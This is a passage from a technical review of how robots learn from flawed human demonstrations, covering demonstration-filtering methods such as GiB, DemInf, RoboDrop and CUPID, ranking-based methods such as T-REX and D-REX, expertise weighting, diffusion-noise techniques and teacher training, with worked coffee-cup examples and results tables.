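A teacher who fumbles while grasping a cup may still carry it perfectly, so deleting the whole recording wastes good data. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes only the faulty parts.

GiB begins with whole demonstrations, using an earlier method called BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery), which Sojib and Begum published in 2024. BED trains a policy and at the same time gives each demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it minimises

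Σ wᵢCᵢ + k(mN − Σ wᵢ)²,

where N is the number of demonstrations and Cᵢ measures how inconsistent demonstration i is. Cᵢ grows if the recorded actions differ from the ones the policy predicts, if the demonstration ends somewhere unusual, or if it gets there by an unusual path. A weight near 0 removes that cost from the total. The second term stops BED from giving every demonstration a weight of 0, because it penalises a total weight far from mN. The user sets m, the share of demonstrations they expect to be good, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

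Suppose a person keeps the cup level in nine demonstrations and tips it by 30 degrees in one. A policy that averages the demonstrations will tip the cup by 3 degrees, so its squared error is 9 for each level demonstration and 729 for the tipped one. If BED has to discard one demonstration, discarding the tipped one reduces the total squared error most.

GiB then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as grasping the cup, carrying it and setting it down. On the real robot, a script found the boundaries from events such as the gripper opening or the hand rising above a set height. For each subtask, GiB takes the demonstrations that BED rated good and calculates the mean μ and covariance S of their features. These are not hand-picked features like tilt, but numbers that BED's neural network has learned to extract from the camera images and the robot's own readings. The distance of any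 moment z from the good demonstrations is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees for tilt and 5 centimetres for height, a tilt 6 degrees from the mean has a distance of 3, while a height 6 centimetres above the mean has a distance of 1.2. The covariance also accounts for features that normally change together.

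Finally, GiB averages the distance over each subtask, ranks the subtasks from all the demonstrations together, and removes the worst ones. The user has to choose how many to remove. In one simulated task, removing 40 subtasks worked best. Removing fewer left errors in the data, and removing more discarded too much useful data.

Averaging the distance over a subtask could hide a brief mistake. A ten-second subtask with a distance of 1 for nine seconds and 8 for one second has an average of 1.7, so it would rank as better than a harmless but slightly unusual subtask with a distance of 2 throughout.

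### Results with lay users and staged errors

Sojib and colleagues collected demonstrations in simulation from five people aged 31 to 61 with no technical or gaming background. The participants used a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, rather than guiding an arm by hand. Each gave 10 to 20 demonstrations after a brief tutorial, and their errors arose naturally.

Many of these demonstrations were so flawed that policies trained on them often never succeeded. The researchers therefore mixed them with demonstrations from an expert, one of the authors. Two of the four tasks used 40 expert and 30 lay demonstrations, and expert demonstrations were also the majority in the other two.

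The real robot's task was to pick up a toy-sized piece of broccoli, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. Letting lay users make mistakes with a real arm seemed too risky, so two of the researchers gave 40 good demonstrations and 20 bad ones that imitated common errors. The table shows success rates for the same kind of policy trained on data treated in different ways.

| Training data | Simulation, mean of four tasks | Real robot, full task |
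|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Only the demonstrations known to be good | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Whole demonstrations removed by BED | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Subtasks removed by GiB | 0.73 | 0.70 |

GiB had the highest average in both settings. In simulation, its lead over BED was smaller than the variation between training runs, so those results provide little evidence that dividing the task into parts helped.

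The much larger improvement on the real robot is hard to interpret. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations gave the same 0.15 as training on everything, so removing the staged errors cannot by itself explain a rise to 0.70. GiB also kept the good parts of the bad demonstrations, and this extra data may have helped, but BED discards whole demonstrations and still reached 0.45. Differences between training runs may account for some of the gap. The two results of 0.15 also come from only 20 attempts each, compared with 40 for BED and GiB.

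### When most teachers make the same mistake

Sojib and colleagues state that their method assumes good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. This held in simulation because they had added enough expert demonstrations. A household with only untrained teachers would not have a majority of good demonstrations.

An error that most teachers share therefore counts as correct. Suppose it is awkward to hold the wrist level near the shelf, so people tip the cup by 30 degrees in six demonstrations and keep it level in four. The average tilt is 18 degrees. The squared difference from that average is 144 for each tipped demonstration and 324 for each level one, so the level ones look inconsistent. If the software keeps the six most consistent demonstrations, it will keep the six that tip the cup. Filtering then raises the average tilt from 18 degrees to 30 and removes every correct demonstration.

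The consistency measures that Sakr and colleagues used have the same weakness. Random slips are much safer to filter this way because they differ from one another, so none is likely to become the majority.

Filtering could also remove physical corrections. If a robot adds corrections to its demonstrations and someone has pushed its arm away from a laptop in five runs out of fifty, a filter that discards unusual data might delete the pushes and keep the behaviour the person was trying to change. None of the studies tested this.

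Good demonstrations that are in the minority are not always rejected, however. In another simulated task, people could lift a pot by either handle. The data contained 20 good demonstrations for each handle and 20 faulty ones, and BED identified all the faulty ones without rejecting either handle, apparently because its network had learned to represent both good ways of lifting the pot as the same task.

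### How well the robot's readings predict the action

DemInf, the method in Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores a demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

The entropy H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they remain given the state. Good data has varied actions that depend predictably on the state.

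Suppose a vase is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the person should carry the cup past it on the other side. If they always do, H(A) is 1 bit and H(A | S) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they choose the wrong side one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If they always go left, their actions are perfectly predictable, but the mutual information is 0 and the robot would learn nothing about vases from them.

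Real states and actions are images and long lists of numbers, so DemInf first trains neural networks to compress both. For each recorded moment, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar moment, treating moments as similar only if both their states and their actions are similar. It then counts how many moments have states within that distance, and how many have actions within it. If similar states usually go with similar actions, both counts stay small and the moment gets a high score. If people did many different things in the same state, the count for states is large and the score is low. DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

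It does not remove individual moments, because some necessary ones are hard to predict, such as the instant when the gripper should close. Deleting every such moment would prevent the robot from learning to grasp.

In simulation, filtering with DemInf improved success at moving a can by more than 10% over training on all the data. It also raised scores in tests with data from novices operating a two-armed robot, though each test had only ten trials. Training on all the data did slightly better than filtering at putting a pen in a cup, even though half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed the extra data. In the drawer experiment by Sojib and colleagues, DemInf reached 0.40, close to BED.

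Predictability is a doubtful sign of quality in hand-guided demonstrations, for two reasons. Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf may give high scores to predictable pauses that make no progress, and people who guide an arm pause often. DemInf also lowers the score of actions that depend on something only the teacher can perceive. Filtering by these scores may therefore remove the occasional detour around the kettle, and the policy would then carry the cup straight through the steam.

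### How a demonstration would change the policy

A more direct approach is to estimate how each demonstration affects the robot that learns from it. Researchers could measure this by training a new policy with a different demonstration left out each time, but that would take far too long, so they use gradients instead. The gradient of an example gives the direction in which training on it would shift the policy's internal numbers.

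Suppose a policy has only one number, the tilt of the cup near the shelf, currently set to 3 degrees. Training on a level demonstration lowers the number, and training on one with a 30-degree tilt raises it. A trusted level demonstration would also lower it, so the first demonstration agrees with the trusted one and the second conflicts with it. A real policy has millions or billions of numbers, so the software compares the directions in which two examples would change them, for example by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

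In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) compare each recorded moment with every moment in a small set of trusted demonstrations and use only the best match as its score. Averaging over all the matches would add noise, because a trusted example of grasping is little help in judging a moment of carrying. They then average the scores within each demonstration and keep the highest-scoring demonstrations.

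They tested this on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of grasping a banana, 40 of which had failed. The trusted set was ten other successful demonstrations. Policies trained on the selected data succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival selection method. They used the true number of successes to tell the software how many demonstrations to keep, but a home user might not know that number.

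In *RoboDrop*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) score each moment by comparing it with the ten trusted moments that look most similar in the camera images. They do this during one pass of training, so the scores reflect the policy at different stages. They then average the scores over each demonstration, discard that policy, and train a new one on the data they keep.

The real-robot data covered four tasks, each with 80 teleoperated demonstrations by proficient operators and 20 by non-experts. Ten of the proficient operators' demonstrations served as the trusted set. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised average success from 35.00% (28 of 80 attempts) to 63.75% (51 of 80). When a rule automatically chose how many to remove, average success was 67.5%.

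A simpler method, which looks for demonstrations similar to the trusted ones, reached a 58.75% success rate, only four successes fewer than RoboDrop at the same 20%. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from having trusted examples. Sorting demonstrations by length alone also separated proficient operators from non-experts fairly well. For a random pair with one demonstration from each group, length would rank the two correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 98% for RoboDrop.

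### Using the robot's own successes and failures

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do without trusted demonstrations. They train a policy on everything, run it, and record whether each run succeeds. For each action the robot took, they estimate how much each demonstration had made that action more or less likely. The score of a demonstration ξ is then

score(ξ) = average over runs of [R × influence of ξ on the actions in that run],

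where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration loses points if it encouraged the actions in failed runs and gains points if it discouraged them. This works even if every run fails. The real-robot experiments used 25 runs per task.

One of these experiments shows that a policy that follows the majority of its demonstrations can fail even when no demonstrator made a mistake. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin every time and never succeeded.

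CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, after which the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. DemInf's policy kept sliding the bin because the lifting demonstrations varied more, which made them look like poorer data.

Judging demonstrations by their results gives the software information from outside the recordings, which Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests it needs. But somebody still has to define success. If a run counts as successful whenever the cup reaches the table, a demonstration that spills half the coffee could get a high score.

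Removing data does not always help, even with this method. In one simulated task, deleting almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another about 15% of the data was enough. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation matters most for tasks that need precision.

### Detecting a fault and improving the policy

Three audits from June 2026 examine whether using software to detect faulty demonstrations also leads to better robots. All three use simulated robots and scripted demonstrations with errors that the researcher inserted. They measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

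Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared seven measures on data in which 40% of the demonstrations were faulty. A method that looks for statistical outliers in the actions detected subtle faults, such as a tremor or noisy motion, very well, with an AUROC of 0.97. It was close to guessing, at 0.54, when the fault was that the gripper opened early and dropped the object. A measure of smoothness scored 0.24 on these dropped-object demonstrations, so it usually scored them higher than the good ones.

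These measures use only actions. Opening the gripper is normal at the end of the task but disastrous halfway through, so it is hard to judge from the action alone. The best measure also compared the robot's path with similar demonstrations and had an AUROC of 0.86. Filtering with it raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, while training on only good data gave 62.7%. Filtering therefore recovered 12 of the 27 points lost, which is closer to half than to the third Bedi reports. Bedi deliberately chose one fault that shows up in the actions and another that doesn't, so part of the contrast comes from the design.

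In Bedi (2026), *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, the measure that best detected faulty demonstrations was based on when the gripper opens. It had an AUROC of 0.80, but the policy trained on the data it selected succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Another measure compared each path with the average path of clean demonstrations, so it needed trusted data too. Its AUROC was 0.64, but the resulting policy succeeded 90.0% of the time.

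The gap is large, but the set-up was unusual. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were good and every filter kept 60, so even a perfect filter would have left 44 faulty ones. The policy reached 90.0% on such data but 3.3% on the unfiltered set, so it was probably close to a threshold where a few demonstrations decide what it does. The result is a good reason to test the policy as well as the detector, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be in other set-ups.

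The same audit found a more practical problem with recording length. Good demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while faulty ones ran to the 500-step limit, so several measures achieved a perfect AUROC simply because they were sensitive to length. After Bedi cut all recordings to the same length, one of these measures fell to 0.44. With hand guidance, a long recording would often be a sign of a careful or hesitant teacher rather than a bad demonstration.

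The remaining audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), tested whether it helps to use a separate measure for each phase of the task, choosing whichever works best in that phase. The idea was that a fault might occur in a particular phase, such as lifting an object. The table shows average success over five training runs.

| Task | No filtering | One measure for the whole motion | One measure applied in every phase | A separate measure for each phase |
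|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 58.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 30.7% | 48.0% | 22.7% |

Separate measures were never the best choice and were the worst of the three filters on two tasks. Bedi attributes this to dilution. For example, if demonstrations are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) in each of four phases, one that drops the cup during the lift might score 0 there and 0.8 in the other three, averaging 0.6. A good demonstration that scores 1 in the lift but 0.4 in the other phases, because it looks slightly odd there, would average only 0.55 and rank lower.

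The results varied widely between training runs, ranging from 0% to 100% on task 2 with the single measure for the whole motion. Bedi also writes that no phase had the same best measure in any two tasks, but the paper's results show several matches. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular method than against dividing tasks into parts. GiB also scores parts separately, but it never averages the scores, so a good approach cannot make up for a terrible lift.

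### Repairing the label or keeping the mistake

Sometimes the motion is fine and only its description is wrong. A person might say "put the mug down" while showing the robot how to pick it up. *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for such errors by comparing each recording with others that have similar camera images and robot movements. If most of the similar recordings have a different instruction, the software flags the mismatch and suggests a replacement instruction. It gives less weight to a camera or sensor whose evidence is ambiguous.

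One test used real-robot demonstrations with 30% of the instructions randomly changed. Each policy had 80 attempts at simple actions with a mug or a piece of paper.

| Treatment of the flagged instructions | Overall success | Success at placing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 73.8% | 50% |
| Demonstrations removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Instructions replaced | 90.0% | 65% |

Removal produced only four more successes than doing nothing, which could easily be chance. Relabelling produced 13 more. Holk and colleagues suggest that removal hurt placement because the discarded recordings still contained useful examples of how to control the arm. However, each policy was tested on placement only 20 times, and with a rival detection method, placement succeeded more often after removal (60%) than after relabelling (40%). That method's overall success rate was still higher with relabelling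 (85.0%) than with removal (67.5%).

This kind of repair also works only if most of the instructions are already right. It cannot fix a bad motion, because changing the label on a demonstration in which the cup was dropped does not make it a good demonstration of carrying a cup.

But a bad motion may be worth keeping if the person recovers from it. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) trained a robot on demonstrations in which people missed grasps, bumped into shelves and pushed objects too far. The people usually tried again or compensated, and the researchers kept everything, including complete failures. The robot learned to correct its own mistakes, and the paper argues that it would rarely have finished a task otherwise.

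A filter could easily remove these recoveries. In a demonstration that Sojib and colleagues analysed, the operator nudged a fallen coffee pod upright. The Mahalanobis distance rose sharply at that moment, because few other demonstrations contained anything similar, then fell as the task got back on course. The fall suggests a recovery, but GiB ranks subtasks by their average distance and does not yet use this information. Its script for finding subtasks can also fail when people retry a step.

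### Applying these methods to hand guidance

None of these studies tested kinesthetic teaching. GiB's lay users used a SpaceMouse, and the demonstrations for RoboDrop, "Quality over Quantity", DemInf and CUPID's simulated tests came from teleoperation. The same results would hold when people guide the arm by hand only if the recordings were similar in the relevant ways, which is far from certain.

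GiB, DemInf and RoboDrop all judge whether two moments are alike partly from camera images. If the teacher's arm or body is in the picture, the software might group recordings by who was standing where. The problem could be worse for CUPID, because it relates demonstrations that include a person to runs in which the robot is alone. Replaying the demonstrations to record images without the teacher would help, if the replay works.

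To find a fault, the system also needs a recording that captures it. If the system stores only the path of the robot's hand, it cannot detect that the elbow was near its limit. Comparing positions cannot reveal that the teacher supplied the force to press a sponge against the table, or nudged a carton into place with their free hand.

A manufacturer could supply trusted demonstrations for common tasks, but not for the way a particular person likes their coffee carried. If the software compared that person's demonstrations with an expert's, it might delete the preferences it was supposed to learn.

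The biggest obstacle may be too little data. These methods mostly selected from dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, whereas each person in Sakr and colleagues' bottle experiment gave four at a time. With only four, there is hardly a majority to compare a suspicious demonstration against, and deleting one loses a quarter of the data. Asking the person to repeat a suspicious demonstration while they are still beside the robot would probably be safer than deleting it later.

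## Can a robot learn to do better than its teacher showed?

Even someone who tips the cup on every attempt can usually tell which attempt spilled least. Asking them gives the robot information that the recordings lack about which way to improve. If poor demonstrations are deleted, a robot that copies the remaining ones will rarely outperform them. Several methods instead keep the poor ones and try to infer a better motion. They all need some sign of what counts as better, which may come from a person, an assumption, or a set of trusted demonstrations.

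### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. Somebody ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and the software searches for an objective R that gives the better ones higher scores. For two motions ξ₁ and ξ₂, it assumes that

P(ξ₂ is better) = exp(R(ξ₂)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂))),

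which is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. Training adjusts R until these probabilities match the ranking. The robot then looks for high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Because R only has to explain the order of the demonstrations, the motion it scores highest can be better than all of them.

Suppose someone guides a robot arm to carry coffee across a tabletop three times. They are getting used to the arm, so each attempt is steadier and faster than the last, and they rank the three correctly. The table compares two objectives that would each explain this ranking. One takes off a point for every 10 degrees of tilt, and the other for every 5 seconds.

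| Motion | Average tilt | Duration | Score if only tilt counts | Score if only time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | 30° | 20 s | −3 | −4 |
| Middle demonstration | 20° | 15 s | −2 | −3 |
| Best demonstration | 10° | 10 s | −1 | −2 |
| New motion, level and slow | 0° | 20 s | 0 | −4 |
| New motion, tilted and fast | 30° | 5 s | −3 | −1 |

If the robot learns that tilt matters, it will carry the cup level, which nobody showed it, but if it learns that time matters, it will rush the coffee across the table with the cup tilted at 30 degrees. It can't tell from the ranking which is right. With a weight of a on tilt and b on time, neighbouring demonstrations differ by a + b, so only the sum affects the fit. A slow, level demonstration would help, because if the person ranked it first, a would have to be more than twice b.

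When Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on the video game Pong, the learned objective similarly favoured long games that neither side clearly won. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, including Pong, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four, but it scored nothing in the eighth.

Those demonstrations came from partly trained software and were ranked by the games' real scores. With demonstrations from novice human players, also ranked by real score, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three out of five games.

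Rankings from people are less reliable. Online workers watched pairs of games played by the software and chose the better one. Even after the researchers took the most common of six answers, the choices were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. People ranking their own hand-guided demonstrations might be more accurate than these workers when the fault is spilled coffee, but they would probably be less accurate about faults they cannot see, such as a joint close to its limit.

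A robot could also rank demonstrations by when the person gave them, on the assumption that people improve. This worked for T-REX with simulated robots. It would be riskier with people teaching in a single session, because the button-pressing scores in Sakr and colleagues' study did not improve significantly within a session. Practice also tends to make people faster, which is what misleads the robot in the coffee example.

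### Making worse attempts automatically

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy by behaviour cloning. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the resulting attempts by assuming that more randomness makes the behaviour worse. This can produce as many ranked attempts as needed. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, again with software as the demonstrator. In one of the eight, it did so by exploiting a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

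The paper also proves that a robot will outperform its teacher if

(best possible score) − (teacher's score) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error in the learned score at any moment, γ is the discount on the future, and ε_Φ measures how far the robot's behaviour is from the best behaviour. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the teacher has to fall short of the best behaviour by more than 2 points. A bad teacher is therefore easier to beat than a good one if the learned objective is equally accurate in both cases, but it probably won't be.

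More rankings help only if they rule out weights that the earlier ones allow. According to the same paper, seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the possible weights. The three comparisons in the coffee example all give the same condition, that a + b is positive, so together they rule out only half.

Adding noise helps D-REX detect some faults but not others. A trembling motion trembles more as the noise increases, so D-REX can learn that smoother is better. But if the teacher always tips the cup by 30 degrees near the shelf, the cloned policy does the same, and noise might change the tilt to 20 degrees in one run and 40 in another. A tilt of 30 degrees is then typical of the top-ranked runs, so D-REX may learn to value it. It could therefore reinforce systematic errors that more demonstrations also fail to remove.

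In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) raise a different objection, which is that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If it ranks three runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the best fit scores the middle run halfway between the others, just as it would if that run had 50% noise. Their method derives an initial objective from the demonstrations and uses it to estimate how quickly performance falls as noise increases. It fits an S-shaped curve to those estimates, then trains a new objective to match the curve.

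The researchers tested this on a real robot arm, which they guided by hand through five deliberately weak table tennis strokes. The strokes were slow, had little topspin and only just cleared the net. After practising, the robot returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations and with 40% more topspin. These averages cover only successful returns, which made up 75% of its strokes. A method designed to explain the demonstrations without ranking anything succeeded in only 20% of its strokes.

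Here, practice removed a fault that every demonstration shared. But noise made the weak strokes even weaker, so the ranking correctly favored stronger strokes. The ranking might not be correct for a fault such as a tipped cup. The researchers also chose the faults themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about the mistakes an untrained teacher would make.

Noise is also a limited source of bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) later pointed out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that the effect of noise depends on whether it occurs at a vital moment, and that noise does not produce the full range of ways to do a task badly. For example, random movements will rarely set a cup down gently but half over the edge of the table.

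Practice can't correct a mistake in the robot's objective, because the robot judges its practice by that objective. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that an objective fixed in advance can fail when practice takes the robot into situations that nobody demonstrated. Practice is easier to arrange for table tennis, where a machine can keep serving balls, than for handling hot coffee.

### Giving more weight to better teachers

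When several people teach the same robot, it can try to work out who is good at what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called ILEED that needs no ranking and no trusted expert, only a record of who gave each demonstration. It assumes that teacher i chooses action a in situation s with probability

πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n,

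where π\* is the ideal policy, n is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the teacher's expertise. At ρ = 1 the teacher follows the ideal policy, and at ρ = 0 they act at random. ILEED estimates π\* and ρ together, and ρ can vary with the situation, so one person may count as an expert at grasping and another at pouring.

Suppose two people each give ten demonstrations. Anna keeps the cup level in nine of hers and Ben in four of his. A robot that copied all 20 equally would tip the cup 35% of the time. ILEED instead compares two explanations of the demonstrations. If keeping the cup level is ideal, Anna's expertise is 0.8 and Ben's is 0. If tipping it is ideal, Anna's is 0 and Ben's is 0.2. The first explanation makes the demonstrations about 32 times as likely as the second does, so the robot learns to keep the cup level.

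ILEED gives Anna's demonstrations more weight because she is more predictable, whether or not she is right. If Ben had tipped the cup all ten times, tipping would have explained the demonstrations better, and ILEED would have treated him as the expert. The model cannot represent a teacher who is reliably wrong, because the worst teacher it can represent acts at random. It also does no better than ordinary behaviour cloning when there is only one teacher or when all the teachers behave identically.

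Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on simulated players in grid games, people's chess endgames, and robot demonstrations people gave by remote control. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. None of these tests involved hand guidance, where expertise might be harder to estimate from the few demonstrations each person gives.

### Checking one kind of input against another

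A single teacher can check their own demonstrations by giving other kinds of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, trains one objective on all three kinds of input in its title. The software makes small random bends in each demonstration and trains the objective to score the original above the bent versions. It also trains the objective to score a physical correction above the stretch of motion it replaced and above bent versions of the correction. The robot can also show the person two motions and ask which is better, choosing a pair that three separately trained versions of the objective disagree about.

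One kind of input could correct errors in another. If someone tips the cup by 30 degrees in a demonstration, the software will treat 30 degrees as better than 25 or 35. When the robot repeats the tilt, the person may notice and push the cup level, or choose a motion that keeps the cup level over one that doesn't. Choosing takes no skill with the arm. However, the software gives each kind of input equal weight and keeps the original demonstration, so a correction has to outweigh the mistake instead of replacing it.

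Mehta and Losey tested the method with 15 people from a university campus, who taught a real arm through physical contact. Each person taught one of three tasks using four learning methods, giving six inputs per method. For the combined method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Its final motions were significantly closer to the correct ones than two rival methods' motions on every task, and closer than the third's on one task. Participants thought it learned better, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach.

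The rival methods used different algorithms as well as different inputs, so this doesn't show that the mixture of inputs made the difference. A simulation gives better evidence because it used the same algorithm and six inputs every time. Combining all three kinds of input worked better than using any one or two. But the simulated teachers knew the right objective and tried to give the best input for it. Neither test measured whether a person's corrections or preferences undid a mistake in their demonstrations.

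All these inputs depend on the assumption that the person is deliberately improving the motion, so a careless push can mislead this method too.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

Mistakes can be useful if the teacher goes on to fix them. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) trained a policy on demonstrations from one person, who moved a virtual gripper with a mouse and keyboard and tried again after missing a grasp. Although the policy trained only in simulation, with a real arm it put a box on a shelf in 80% of attempts and pushed a box into position in 60%. If the gripper slid past the corner of the box without moving it, the robot tried again closer to the middle.

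The researchers credit the retries in the training data, but they did not train a policy on clean demonstrations for comparison. The policy also had a memory and could represent several alternative motions. Without the memory, its success rate at pushing the box in simulation fell from 95% to 15%, so the retries alone were not enough.

A robot that learns the recovery may learn the mistake too. Imagine a robot that misses 10% of its grasps because of a fault such as a badly calibrated camera. If it has only seen perfect demonstrations, it may be unable to recover from a miss, so it fails 10% of the time. Suppose it instead trains on a teacher who misses 20% of grasps and retries after each miss. If it copies the misses as well as the retries, it will miss 28% of its grasps.

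| Share of misses the robot recovers from | Final failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 64% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% |

In this example, the flawed demonstrations help only if the robot recovers from more than about 64% of its misses. That seems achievable when a missed grasp leaves the cup standing where it was. The robot cannot recover from spilling the coffee, so demonstrations with spills would only add to the failures.

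A person guiding the robot by hand may also recover from a mistake in a way the robot cannot, such as by picking up a fallen carton with their free hand. Ideally, the robot would learn how to recover from a mistake without learning the mistake itself, but this study did not attempt that.

### Using only the reliable part of flawed data

Two methods from 2026 do separate good and bad aspects of the same demonstration, though not by dividing it into stretches of time. They build on how diffusion models and similar policies learn, by removing random noise from a motion. Strong noise leaves only the broad route visible, so the policy learns the overall plan, while weak noise lets it learn fine detail. For example, noise of 5 centimetres hides a half-centimetre tremor but not a 30-centimetre detour.

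In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) train on shaky demonstrations only when the noise added during training is strong enough to hide the shakiness. To find that level, they can train a second network to distinguish good motions from flawed ones, then increase the noise until the network can't tell them apart. Demonstrations of the wrong task are useful at low noise levels, where the policy learns details such as how to grasp.

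In a simulated maze, a policy trained on 50 smooth paths succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding 5,000 jittery paths in the usual way raised this to 99.4% but made the motion about twice as rough. Using the jittery paths only at strong noise gave 99.5% and kept the motion as smooth as before. In another test, the robot had to sort blocks by colour, and 200 of its 250 demonstrations put them in the wrong bins. The robot succeeded 61.0% of the time when those demonstrations were discarded, 22.7% when they were included normally, and 93.3% when they were used only at weak noise. The wrong demonstrations did not mislead the robot, even though they were the majority, because the researchers had told it which ones were wrong.

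Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfection for Precision*, apply the same idea to π0.5, the large pretrained model. Their main data came from precise remote-controlled demonstrations. They added less precise demonstrations of the same task, recorded with a gripper that a person moves without a robot. The table shows success over 60 attempts per task on a real robot.

| Training data | 24-pin connector | Sorting bolts and nuts | Plugging in a cable |
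|---|---|---|---|
| Precise demonstrations only | 48.3% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| With imprecise ones at every noise level | 33.3% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| With imprecise ones at strong noise only | 73.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| With the same number of extra precise ones instead | 75.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% |

The imprecise demonstrations greatly hurt performance on the tasks that needed accuracy when they were used carelessly. When they were used only at strong noise, they were almost as good as additional precise demonstrations, with a difference of one success in 60 on each task. Reducing their influence at every noise level did not have the same effect. On the connector task, none of the reduced weights the researchers tried worked better than leaving the imprecise data out.

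Both methods need someone to supply a set of good demonstrations and say which data are flawed. A manufacturer could do this for a task such as plugging in a cable. A household where everyone is untrained would find it harder, though a person might pick out their own best few attempts, as they would for a ranking.

Neither study used hand-guided demonstrations. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues say their method does not yet handle differences in what the robot observes, and a teacher's arm in the camera images is one such difference. Strong noise should hide tremor and small wobbles in a hand-guided motion well. It is much less suited to a habit such as tipping the cup near the shelf, because noise strong enough to hide a 30-degree tilt would also hide most of what the person showed about holding the cup.

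## Do training and better interfaces make people better teachers?

Software has trouble correcting a habit, such as tipping the cup near the shelf, because a habit looks much like a preference. It might be easier to train the person to hold the cup level, or to change how they record the motion so the tilt never gets into the data. Short training seems to help people operate a robot and choose useful examples, but there is much less evidence that it keeps their repeated mistakes out of what the robot learns.

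### Manuals, tutorials and videos

Cakmak and Takayama, in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots* (2014), left 30 people alone with a PR2 robot and told them to imagine they had just bought it. The participants, aged 19 to 70, a much wider range than in most studies of physical guidance, programmed the robot by moving its arms and speaking commands such as "save pose". Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten had nothing else, ten also had a step-by-step written tutorial, and ten also had a video, under four minutes long, of someone following the tutorial's steps.

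The table shows how many of the ten people in each group succeeded at each skill, and how long they took on average.

| | Manual only | With tutorial | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pill bottle across a table | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Take the bottle off a shelf | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Pass the bottle between the robot's hands | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Fold a towel | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Minutes programming the first skill | 12.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
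| Minutes programming all four | 31.0 | 29.6 | 25.0 |
| The same, plus time on the tutorial or video | 31.0 | 35.2 | 30.8 |

The video group did best or tied for best on every skill, and only one of its members asked for help, compared with eight in the manual-only group. But with ten people in a group, a gap of two or three successes could be due to chance. The time people saved on programming was also about equal to the time they spent on the video.

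The video group's head start faded as the skills got harder. On the third skill, the video group took almost ten minutes on average and the manual-only group took about five. Cakmak and Takayama suggest that the video's example, a simple wave, was enough preparation only for the first skill. People with just the manual had already learned the commands by trial and error.

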